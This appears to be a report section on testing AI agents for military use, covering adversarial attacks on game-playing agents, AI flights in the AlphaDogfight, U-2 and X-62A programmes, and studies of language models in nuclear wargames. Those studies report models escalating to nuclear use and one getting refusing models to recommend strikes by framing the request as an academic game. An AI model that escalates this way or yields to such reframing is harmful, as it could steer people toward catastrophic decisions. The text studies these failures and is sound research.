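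Removing an agent's options can be equally damaging. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests agents trained by self-play, mostly on small poker games, while an adversary blocks some of their actions. Blocking well-chosen actions did 2.2 times as much harm as blocking random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. An air force faces a similar problem if the enemy can work out which tanker or airfield its plans depend on most. But a planner who loses an airfield can often find another, which makes the loss easier to work around than a blocked action in poker, where players have few alternatives.

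### A test procedure

Suppose a team has trained an agent to repair the daily air plan when a tanker breaks down. A robustness test for the agent could have four parts.

1. Held-out scenarios. Before training starts, the team sets aside some enemy tactics, base layouts and patterns of breakdown, and uses them only for testing. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) does this with six scripted opponents that its agent never meets in training. But *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle agents, so this part can't stand alone.

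2. A search for the worst opponent. The team freezes the agent and trains several adversaries against it from different starting points. It reports the damage each one does and the computation each one needed. After every repair it trains new adversaries. It can also search for situations in which the agent does badly, without training an opponent at all. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method of this kind, called MADRID, which is faster than training an adversary.

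3. Altered sensors and rules. Even if the agent trained with sensor noise, the team tries kinds and amounts of noise that it has not met. It also delays reports, closes airfields and changes the rules of engagement, first one at a time and then together. For each change chosen to do harm, it makes a random change of the same size. If both do similar damage, the agent probably needs a wider range of training. If only the chosen change does, the danger comes mainly from an enemy who knows where to look.

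4. A record of how the agent fails. For each failure, the team notes the loss, the agent's own estimate of success beforehand, and how long the staff had to step in. It also notes whether a planner would have avoided the mistake and whether a person could reproduce the attack. Two agents with the same failure rate can differ greatly here. If an agent's confidence falls an hour before its plan breaks down, the staff have time to take over, but an agent that fails as KataGo did gives them almost none.

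### Human planners are exploitable too

An enemy can also deceive human planners, so a flaw in an agent is not enough reason to reject it. Ataraxos, the Stratego agent, lost only one game to an expert who had time to look for its weaknesses, but this is limited evidence of safety. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its flaws until the team trained a program to look for them.

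Tseng and colleagues offer a more useful standard, calling a program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a losing blunder that a person would avoid. KataGo clearly fails this test because it loses to the ring attack, which even novices can quickly learn to defend against. An air campaign has no obvious benchmark of this kind, because experienced planners may disagree about what counts as a blunder.

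A direct comparison would test human staff, the agent, and staff using the agent in the same scenarios, with the same information and time. An opposing team would get the same number of attempts to find weaknesses in each. The main results would be the largest loss the opposing team could inflict on each, and how that loss changed over repeated encounters. Staff may learn to expect a feint after falling for it once, but a frozen agent will keep falling for it until someone retrains it.

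The opposing team should then repeat the exercise with a copy of the agent to practise against. The team could play millions of games against the copy, which it could never do against a human staff, and an enemy who stole the software could do the same. If the agent still lost less than the staff, the fact that humans can also be exploited would be a good argument for using it. If it lost less only while its software stayed secret, the case for using it would depend on how well the air force could protect that software.

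## Moving a trained agent from simulation to aircraft

An agent that does well in a simulator may still fail on a real aircraft. Since 2020, the US military has tested AI in simulated dogfights, then in operating a spy plane's radar, and then in flying an F-16 fighter.

### AlphaDogfight: five wins in a simulator

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16s in close combat. The contest prepared the way for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that aims to build pilots' trust in AI. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and a set of practice opponents, the best of which learned by self-play. Eight teams entered, and the winner was Falco, an agent from a small company called Heron Systems. Falco beat Lockheed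 Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4, then won all five of its fights against an F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger.

Heron trained Falco with reinforcement learning. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, the training took about five weeks and billions of dogfights against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, controls and networks. Falco won mainly through its aim. It turned hard towards its opponent at the start and attacked as the two aircraft closed head-on. Banger survived these first passes only in the last fight.

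The rules of the contest suited this tactic.

| Condition | In the trials | In real flying |
|---|---|---|
| Data on the opponent | Exact and complete | Estimates from sensors |
| Weapon | A cone 3,000 feet long and 1 degree wide, which damaged any aircraft inside it | A gun that someone has to fire at the right moment |
| Distance between aircraft | No minimum | At least 500 feet in training |
| Angle of attack on the opponent | Any | No more than 135 degrees in training |
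| Forces on the pilot | None | Several times the force of gravity |

In the simulation, exact data and a gun that fired automatically made precise steering more valuable than in a real fight. Both aircraft routinely broke the 500-foot rule, but Banger had years of practice obeying it and said he might not be comfortable flying as the agent did. The simulation also helped him, because he sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the strain of hard turns.

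*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons course 5–0. Falco had beaten that agent easily. If a clearly weaker agent also won every round against an expert pilot, the conditions probably explain a good part of both results.

Banger also had only ten minutes, across all five fights, to look for weaknesses. In earlier trials, Heron's agents had dropped to the minimum permitted altitude in almost half of their defensive situations, and Heron spent the months before the final event training them not to. In the last fight Banger took the combat down to that altitude, apparently hoping Falco would make the same mistake, but it didn't. This was one attempt by one pilot, whereas the program that found KataGo's flaw had played a vast number of practice games. Justin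 Mock, a DARPA commentator, said in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) that "in this limited area, in this specific scenario, we've got AI that works".

### ARTUµ: sharing a radar on a U-2

On 15 December 2020, a program called ARTUµ flew on a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft from Beale Air Force Base in California. Its developers had modified MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns games such as Go and chess without being given the rules. TNW's *AI co-pilots US Air Force spy plane for the first time* (2020) reports that ARTUµ trained for over half a million simulated iterations. Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* reports that Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, spoke of more than a million simulated missions, though the two figures may not be measures of the same thing.

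ARTUµ controlled the radar and tactical navigation while a pilot flew the aircraft. During a simulated missile strike, ARTUµ needed the radar to search for enemy launchers, and the pilot needed it to watch for hostile aircraft. ARTUµ decided which of them used the radar, and the pilot could not overrule it.

According to Beale Air Force Base's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020), the developers built the test scenario and used another computer algorithm as the opponent. No enemy tried to fool the program with countermeasures. The announcement reports success but gives no score, so readers can't tell whether ARTUµ shared the radar better than a pilot or a simple rule would have. The pilot, call sign Vudu, called the AI's role "very narrow", though it performed well on the tasks it had. "I was still very much the pilot in command," Vudu said in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes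 Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020).

The U-2 flight showed one way to limit an agent. Roper compared the aircraft's software to a breaker box because it gave ARTUµ full control of the radar and switched off its access to other subsystems. This made the test safer, but Aviation Week suggests it may have reduced ARTUµ's performance. ARTUµ had no control over the U-2's passive receivers, which pick up enemy signals and often indicate where to point the radar.

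### The X-62A: an agent at the controls of a fighter

The X-62A is an F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew it over Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several flights against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, which he did not specify.

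In September 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks flying against a human-piloted F-16. Its agents began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Unlike Falco, the agents had to respect the aircraft's structural limits, avoid collisions and follow combat training rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

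*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. That is nearly 5,000 lines per flight, although the total doesn't separate corrections to the agents from other changes. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but didn't need to during the dogfights.

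Officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the AI won. They said the flights were meant to show that they could test such agents safely. The flights are therefore good evidence that an AI agent can fly a fighter close to another aircraft without an accident, but they provide no public evidence of how well it fights.

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, claimed in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't say whether he meant flights or simulations. He attributed the wins to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for a pilot and a microsecond for the AI. This exaggerates the difference, because an agent also has to wait for its sensors and controls. Falco, for example, sent new commands only about ten times a second.

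The X-62A agents still had one of Falco's main advantages. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who later managed DARPA's follow-on programme, told *Aerospace America* that the agents received "perfect" information and dealt with simulations instead of live sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* adds that the aircraft faced no jamming or other interference and no uncooperative opponents, and flew no missions other than air-to-air combat.

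### AIR: the same sensors as a human pilot

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to close these gaps. It addresses combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and missiles. DARPA's *AIR* lists problems that earlier research avoided, including real sensors, larger battles, deception and incomplete knowledge of the enemy.

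DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of several with a kit called VENOM, which lets a pilot switch between human and AI control without changing the jet's core software. A test pilot took off, handed control to the agent, and took control back for the landing. Apart from the kit, these are ordinary F-16s, so agents will have to use the same sensors and communications as the rest of the fleet.

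Most of the programme is still ahead. The agents will begin with dogfighting, then fight single opponents at increasing distances, then fly in pairs, and finally fight four against four, which Valpiani says takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to learn. They will also face electronic warfare at some stage, and their weapons will be simulated. In 2025, DARPA extended one company's work on coordinating aircraft through 2028 (*STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025). The agents should eventually go to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters.

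It is easy to assume that all these agents learned as Falco did, but the published accounts don't establish this.

| System | Most realistic setting | Method named in the accounts above |
|---|---|---|
| Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent | Simulated dogfight | Reinforcement learning |
| ARTUµ | Radar of a U-2 in flight | Modified MuZero, which uses reinforcement learning |
| X-62A agents | Practice combat against a crewed F-16 | "Machine learning" |
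| AIR agents | Flight in a modified F-16 | "AI" |

Machine learning is a broader term than game-style training and also covers programs that imitate recordings of human pilots. In European Security & Defence (2024), BAE Systems, one of the AIR contractors, also describes its work as machine learning. DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors developed the agents for the VENOM aircraft. Anyone who cites the F-16 flights as a success for game-style training needs to know how the particular agent learned.

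### Swift: correcting a simulator with 50 seconds of flight

Researchers have published far more about a small racing drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. Three champion pilots had a week to practise on the course, with drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift's.

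| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of an international open world cup | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. If it were evenly matched with the champions, it would win at least 15 races about one time in five, so the results show that Swift was level with them but not that it was better.

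Kaufmann and colleagues trained it in four steps:

1. An agent practised in a simulator for 100 million time steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Its reward was for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in the camera's view, with a penalty for crashing.
2. The agent flew the real course three times, about 50 seconds in all. External cameras tracked the drone's exact position and supplied it to the agent.
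3. The researchers compared this record with what the drone's own sensors had reported and with how the simulator said the drone should have moved. They added both kinds of error to the simulator.
4. The agent practised for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator, then raced using only its own sensors.

To correct the simulated physics, the program finds the five moments in the flight record most similar to the current one and adjusts the simulator's prediction by its average error at those moments. If the simulator predicts an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, and the real drone fell short by an average of 1.5 in those five cases, the corrected prediction is 18.5. Sensor errors varied more from one flight to the next, so the researchers used a statistical model that produces a different plausible error each time. The agent then couldn't learn to rely on any particular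 error.

Swift's ten losses show where the simulator was still incomplete. Four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with the other drone and two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it couldn't avoid the other drone or slow down to protect a lead, as the human pilots did. It also hadn't trained to recover after a crash, and a change in lighting could make it fail.

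### Varying the simulator instead

Real flight data for a fighter is expensive to collect, and for a new aircraft it may not exist. Developers can instead vary the simulator at random during training, a method called domain randomisation. If the simulated aircraft is sometimes heavier, sometimes slower to respond and sometimes short of power, the agent has to learn to fly all of these versions, and the real aircraft may fall within their range.

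Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) used this method for vision in *Deep Drone Racing*. They varied the lighting and the appearance of the gates, and their drone then flew a real course without further training. Only the part that interpreted camera images was trained this way, while a conventional planner and controller flew the drone.

Randomised physics worked less well in the Swift study. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with an agent trained on randomised physics and sensor readings. Both completed the course under ideal conditions, but under more realistic physics or sensor errors, the randomised agent couldn't finish a single lap, while Swift could. This comparison was unfair because only Swift had used real data, so the researchers repeated part of it with the same model of sensor errors for every method. The other methods improved, but only Swift finished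 reliably. A better choice of random variations might have narrowed the difference.

A developer can combine the two methods by measuring what stays the same from flight to flight, such as how quickly the controls respond, and randomising what changes, such as the weather or the load under the wings. An agent can also estimate some changes as it flies. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) describe a racing drone that estimates its motors' maximum speed as the battery runs down, then adjusts its path. They also warn that champion-level racing systems "remain highly specific to drone racing".

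### Limits enforced by separate software

Training reduces the number of mistakes an agent makes, but it can't guarantee that the agent will never fly too low. Separate software can enforce a minimum altitude regardless of how the agent works. Many fighters already have a system that takes control when it predicts a collision with the ground, then levels the wings and pulls up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a less abrupt version called Guardrails. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest distance from any limit during the predicted turn is the safety margin, m. The software then mixes two commands:

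command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βm)

Here β controls how early the software begins to intervene. If β is 1, λ is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so the pilot has almost full control. At a margin of 1, λ is 0.37, so a pilot who asks for 4 g when the backup manoeuvre needs 1 g gets about 2.9 g. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

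The team flew the Guardrails software on the X-62A in September 2024, with limits on altitude, position and g-force. A human pilot tried to break the limits, and the software passed all 14 tests. It can supervise an AI agent in the same way, but no agent flew the aircraft in these tests.

Singletary and colleagues prove that Guardrails keeps the aircraft within its limits, but only for a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. In that model, capping the commanded g-force is enough to cap the actual g-force. The real aircraft exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g because its controls lagged behind the command. Engineers can allow for this by setting the software's limit slightly inside the aircraft's actual limit.

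Such software enforces only the limits that someone has written down. It can stop an agent from flying into the ground, but not from chasing a decoy.

### Adding one difficulty at a time

Staged flights let a team find which new condition causes a failure. If an agent flies well against a simulated opponent and badly against a real aircraft, the team can start by examining what changed between the two tests. ACE originally planned to go from simulation to small drones and then to full-size fighters. Hefron said the X-62A let the programme skip the drones and save a year or more.

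Skipping a stage was reasonable because the X-62A had safety pilots and a "safety trip" system. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the system's design with letting a team fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to take over, so before moving an agent to one, a team should check how often the safety pilots or the safety system had to intervene. An agent that needed frequent interventions to stay safe isn't ready to fly without a pilot.

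### Why one aircraft is easier than a campaign

Fifty seconds of data were enough to correct Swift's simulator because the same drone on the same course makes similar errors on every lap. Conditions in a military campaign don't repeat this way, because the enemy moves and adapts between raids.

Feedback on an air operations plan is also slower and harder to interpret than feedback on flying. An X-62A team can see within hours whether an update made an agent fly better, but the staff of an air operations centre may wait days to learn what a raid achieved. Even then, they may not know whether a poor result came from the plan, the weather or the enemy's response.

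An aircraft also has a safe fallback, such as flying a level turn or having a pilot switch the agent off. Cancelling an air campaign's orders halfway through the day is less safe, because aircraft are already in the air and troops may be depending on them. The closest equivalent is a staff with its own up-to-date plan, but keeping that plan current would use up much of the labour the AI was supposed to save.

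DARPA chose dogfighting partly for reasons like these. Tim Grayson, one of its office directors, called it "a closed-world problem" in 2020 and said that machines were still a long way from handling battle management. AI has advanced much since then, but an enemy's future decisions are no easier to measure. Some parts of a campaign can be measured, as flying can. Fuel use and flight times follow regular physics, so engineers could use flight records to correct the simulator for an agent that schedules tankers, much as Swift's was corrected.

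Even for a single aircraft, no published result shows how an agent performs against a pilot who has studied it over many fights, or when an enemy is jamming its sensors. AIR's plans cover jamming and groups of aircraft, and Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that flights with several aircraft are the next planned step. None of the stages that Valpiani describes involves ranking targets or deciding which missions to cancel when there are too few tankers, so a team that wants an agent for that work will need to test it separately with an operations staff.

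## Using language models as planners and wargame players

Falco, Swift and the TigerClaw agents each practised one task in a simulator until they were good at it, and they can do only that task. A language model instead gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of writing, which includes decades of work on military strategy. Developers then usually train it further, with rewards for answers that people rate highly.

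A language model can therefore give an officer a plan, with reasons, in seconds, even for a scenario that nobody has simulated. The officer can change the plan with another sentence, whereas a game-trained agent would probably need more training. But reading about river crossings gives a language model no feedback on its own plans, while the agent in the counter game lowered its estimate of a move every time that move lost.

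Researchers therefore mostly use games to test skill that language models acquired elsewhere, whereas AlphaZero acquired its skill by playing games.

### Cicero: a language model attached to a planner

Meta's Cicero, which played Diplomacy in 2022, combined the two kinds of learning. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this guarantee no longer holds once players need allies, because copies of an agent may settle on habits that people don't share. An earlier self-play agent of theirs was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans.

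Cicero repeated the following steps as it negotiated:

1. A model trained on human games predicted each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner shifted those predictions towards moves that would benefit the player making them, then looked for Cicero's best reply.
3. The language model received the planned moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to, and wrote a message that fitted them.
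4. Filters threw out messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or gave away something useful to an enemy.

The planner's predictions balance what people usually do against what would pay. It gives each move a weight, and the chance of a move is its share of the total weight:

weight = h × e^(v/λ)

Here h is how often people make the move in that situation, and v is its expected value, which Cicero estimated with the help of self-play. The higher λ is, the closer the predictions stay to human habits. Suppose people retreat 80 per cent of the time and attack 20 per cent, but attacking is worth one point more. The planner predicts an attack 22 per cent of the time if λ is 10, 40 per cent if λ is 1, and 93 per cent if λ is 0.25. Because the value of a move depends on what everyone else does, the planner repeats the calculation and averages the results.

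The language model was trained on 12.9 million messages from human games. Experts rated its messages in 126 situations and found that 62 per cent were consistent with the state of the game when the model had no information about the board. The figure was 84 per cent when the model was given the board, and 87 per cent when it was also given the planned moves.

Cicero then played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the five-minute turns helped to hide its occasional contradictory messages. Cicero also considered only how a message would affect the current turn's moves, so it couldn't account for the harm that a broken promise might later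 do to an alliance.

For military planning, how the system divided the work is more interesting than its score. The planner chose the moves, and the language model only generated dialogue about them. But the planner relied on an exact copy of the game's rules and on records of about 125,000 human games, and a headquarters planning a coalition campaign has no equivalent of either.

### COA-GPT: a plan from a prompt

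COA-GPT, from the Army Research Laboratory, has the language model write the whole plan. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested it on the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw, the same river-crossing battle that the laboratory's game-trained agents had fought.

OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, or its image-reading counterpart, received instructions to act as a commander's assistant, along with a few sentences of doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence. The user then supplied the mission, the coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every unit on both sides. One version also received an image of the map. The model replied with a name for the plan, a summary of the strategy and one order for each friendly unit. An order could direct a unit to move to a point on the map and attack whatever it met, or to attack one particular enemy.

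A person can comment on a plan, and COA-GPT then rewrites it. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments every time. They first told COA-GPT to have both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit. They then told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges, split the other ground units into two groups, and send them toward the enemy's two artillery units.

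Each version of COA-GPT produced five plans, and the game ran each plan ten times. The scoring followed the original TigerClaw reward, which added points for crossing the wadi and destroying enemy units and subtracted points for retreats and losses.

Even without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the game-trained agents. The version with the image scored about the same as those agents. Comments raised the scores and made them more consistent. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert, who fought 15 battles with a mouse and keyboard.

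The paper's strongest results are COA-GPT's speed and flexibility. It produced a plan in seconds, while the best earlier agent had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The comparison leaves out the training of GPT-4 Turbo, but OpenAI had already done that, and the same model can attempt other scenarios.

### What a good StarCraft score leaves out

COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the game-trained agents did and destroyed about as many enemy units. Under the scoring rule, its higher score must have come mainly from getting more units across the wadi or from having fewer retreat. Crossing is part of the mission, but a plan that rushed every unit over the nearest bridge would also earn those points. Goecks and Waytowich didn't test such a plan, so it is unknown how much of the score required planning skill.

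They think the losses were higher because each unit received one order at the start and followed it until the battle ended. The human expert and the game-trained agents could change their orders throughout.

The enemy was also unusually easy to plan against. Its ground units took up fixed positions at the crossings, its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol, and the prompt gave the location of each, so a plan made at the start was unlikely to go out of date. The score still had no points for seizing Objective Lion, although the prompt included an instruction to seize it.

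The two comments contained tactical ideas, such as attacking the artillery, so the person who wrote them deserves some of the credit for the extra points. The improvement does show that COA-GPT can follow instructions. Because every plan received the same comments, the experiment can't show whether an officer would notice a bad plan or accept it through automation bias.

GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, and a current model might do much better. A current model would still need a harder test, in which some enemy units are hidden and the others can react. Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic enemy among their aims for later work.

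### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers use wargames to study what language models tend to choose, whether or not they play well. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, making 21 games.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received them as descriptions without numbers. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

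| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win columns leave out games in which a model played itself. The last column counts any action ranked at or above tactical nuclear use. That includes strategic nuclear threats, which rank higher even though nobody fires a weapon, so actual nuclear use may have been rarer.

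GPT-5.2 changed the most, reaching the level of nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of those scenarios. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose extreme actions short of all-out nuclear war, and a rule that simulates accidents raised them to all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

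No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Payne suggests that training may make giving in hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules penalized concessions. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on therefore lost territory. Restraint might save millions of lives in a real crisis, but it earned no points in the game. That also helps explain why GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against the other models.

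Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. The team comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that also builds military planning software. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 questions. Eight models answered every question five times.

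About half of the scenarios concern escalation. In these, the model recommends no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. ERNIE 4.5 recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers and GLM-4.7 in 23 per cent, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent.

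Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models also chose these options more often when the question included a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

A model often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and at least four runs agreed on 67 per cent. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows random variation, so some disagreement was inevitable. But an officer who asked only once could not know that asking again might bring different advice.

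Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's games it reached the level of nuclear use 64 per cent of the time, while in the benchmark it chose nuclear use in at most 1.9 per cent of answers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a model has many turns in which to escalate during a game but only one answer to each benchmark question. A single escalation rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test.

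Other studies have had similar results. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more after wording that primed them for coercion, and legal wording strongly reduced escalation. In an earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions across three English-language crises.

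Payne concluded at the time that earlier warnings about escalation were too simple. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a simulation that led to one such warning. Language models ran eight countries through a 14-day crisis, and all five models in the study were prone to sudden escalation. Payne published the nuclear games six months after his calmer result.

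### Whether simulated choices predict real advice

Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) got all nine of its models to respond just by presenting the decision as a move in an academic game.

This supports a serious objection to all studies of this kind. A model playing the leader of "State Alpha" may be continuing a familiar sort of story, and stories about nuclear crises tend to escalate. The same model might respond quite differently to a planner asking for help with a real operation.

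Payne anticipates part of this objection. His two states resemble the Cold War superpowers, so the three models might all have been acting out the Cold War. He replies that they behaved very differently in the same story, so the story can't have dictated what they did. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that any of the models would behave outside a game as it did in this one.

Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format isn't meant to reproduce how people use language models. A staff officer is more likely to ask for a summary of intelligence reports or a draft of several options. The model could then influence the decision through what it leaves out, without recommending a strike, and a multiple-choice test can't detect that.

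The objection applies to reassuring results too. One escalation in 700 simulated decisions doesn't show that a model is safe to consult in a crisis, and a model that refuses a request in a chat window may comply in a planning tool that presents every request as an exercise.

The evidence that wording changes a model's answers is more useful than the rates themselves. Jensen and colleagues, describing the study that used an academic game, report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A team that plans to use a language model should therefore test it with the tool's real instructions and the kind of requests its staff will make. It could present one scenario as a game, as a training exercise and as a live task, run each version many times, and have officers compare the resulting options.

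### Unfamiliar games and the software around a model

Models have recently become much better at unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games, all solvable by humans, that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 for two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

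| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the second harness with reasoning switched off than in the standard one with maximum reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

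A score reflects both the model and the software around it. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent without explaining that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Someone comparing military planning tools could likewise credit the model with work that the surrounding software did.

The results also suggest that a program may not need vast practice to play an unfamiliar game well. In the second harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened.

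A model that can build a working simulator as it plays could save a military team much of the labour of building one by hand. But ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and no element of chance, so a wrong guess about the rules soon shows up as a wrong prediction. An enemy commander, by contrast, may change tactics just as the model starts to predict them correctly. ARC Prize cautions that the games don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

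### Planning tools for military headquarters

Military headquarters have begun to acquire planning tools that use language models. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced a prototype contract with Scale AI for a planning system called Thunderforge. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system combines Scale AI's software with Anduril's Lattice platform and a Microsoft language model, and US Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were to receive it first.

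Defense One (2025) lists its intended uses as campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment. The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, also describes AI agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. These are programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps.

None of these accounts gives an error rate or compares Thunderforge's plans with those of a human staff. The contract shows that the Pentagon wanted to try such a tool, but that is much weaker evidence that it works than a successful trial would be. The US Air Force's DASH experiments provide more direct evidence about how well AI tools perform, because they compare people working with and without them.

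Thunderforge's uses would also need different tests. Software can check much of a resource plan, such as whether each aircraft exists, has enough fuel and is free at the right time. The work could be divided as in Cicero, with a language model turning a commander's request into missions and limits and a solver doing the scheduling. Software can't check a strategic assessment in the same way, and experienced officers may disagree about whether it is right.

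For either use, a headquarters could give the tool the same request five times and check whether the plans agree. This method comes from the nuclear benchmark, which Scale AI's own researchers helped write.

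## Making the AI a workable teammate

AlphaZero, Falco and most of the other agents described so far learned to beat an opponent. A headquarters would instead put an agent in a human-AI team, in which people and an AI system share a task and depend on each other's actions. Learning to beat people is poor preparation for this, because a partner's mistakes harm the agent instead of helping it as an opponent's would.

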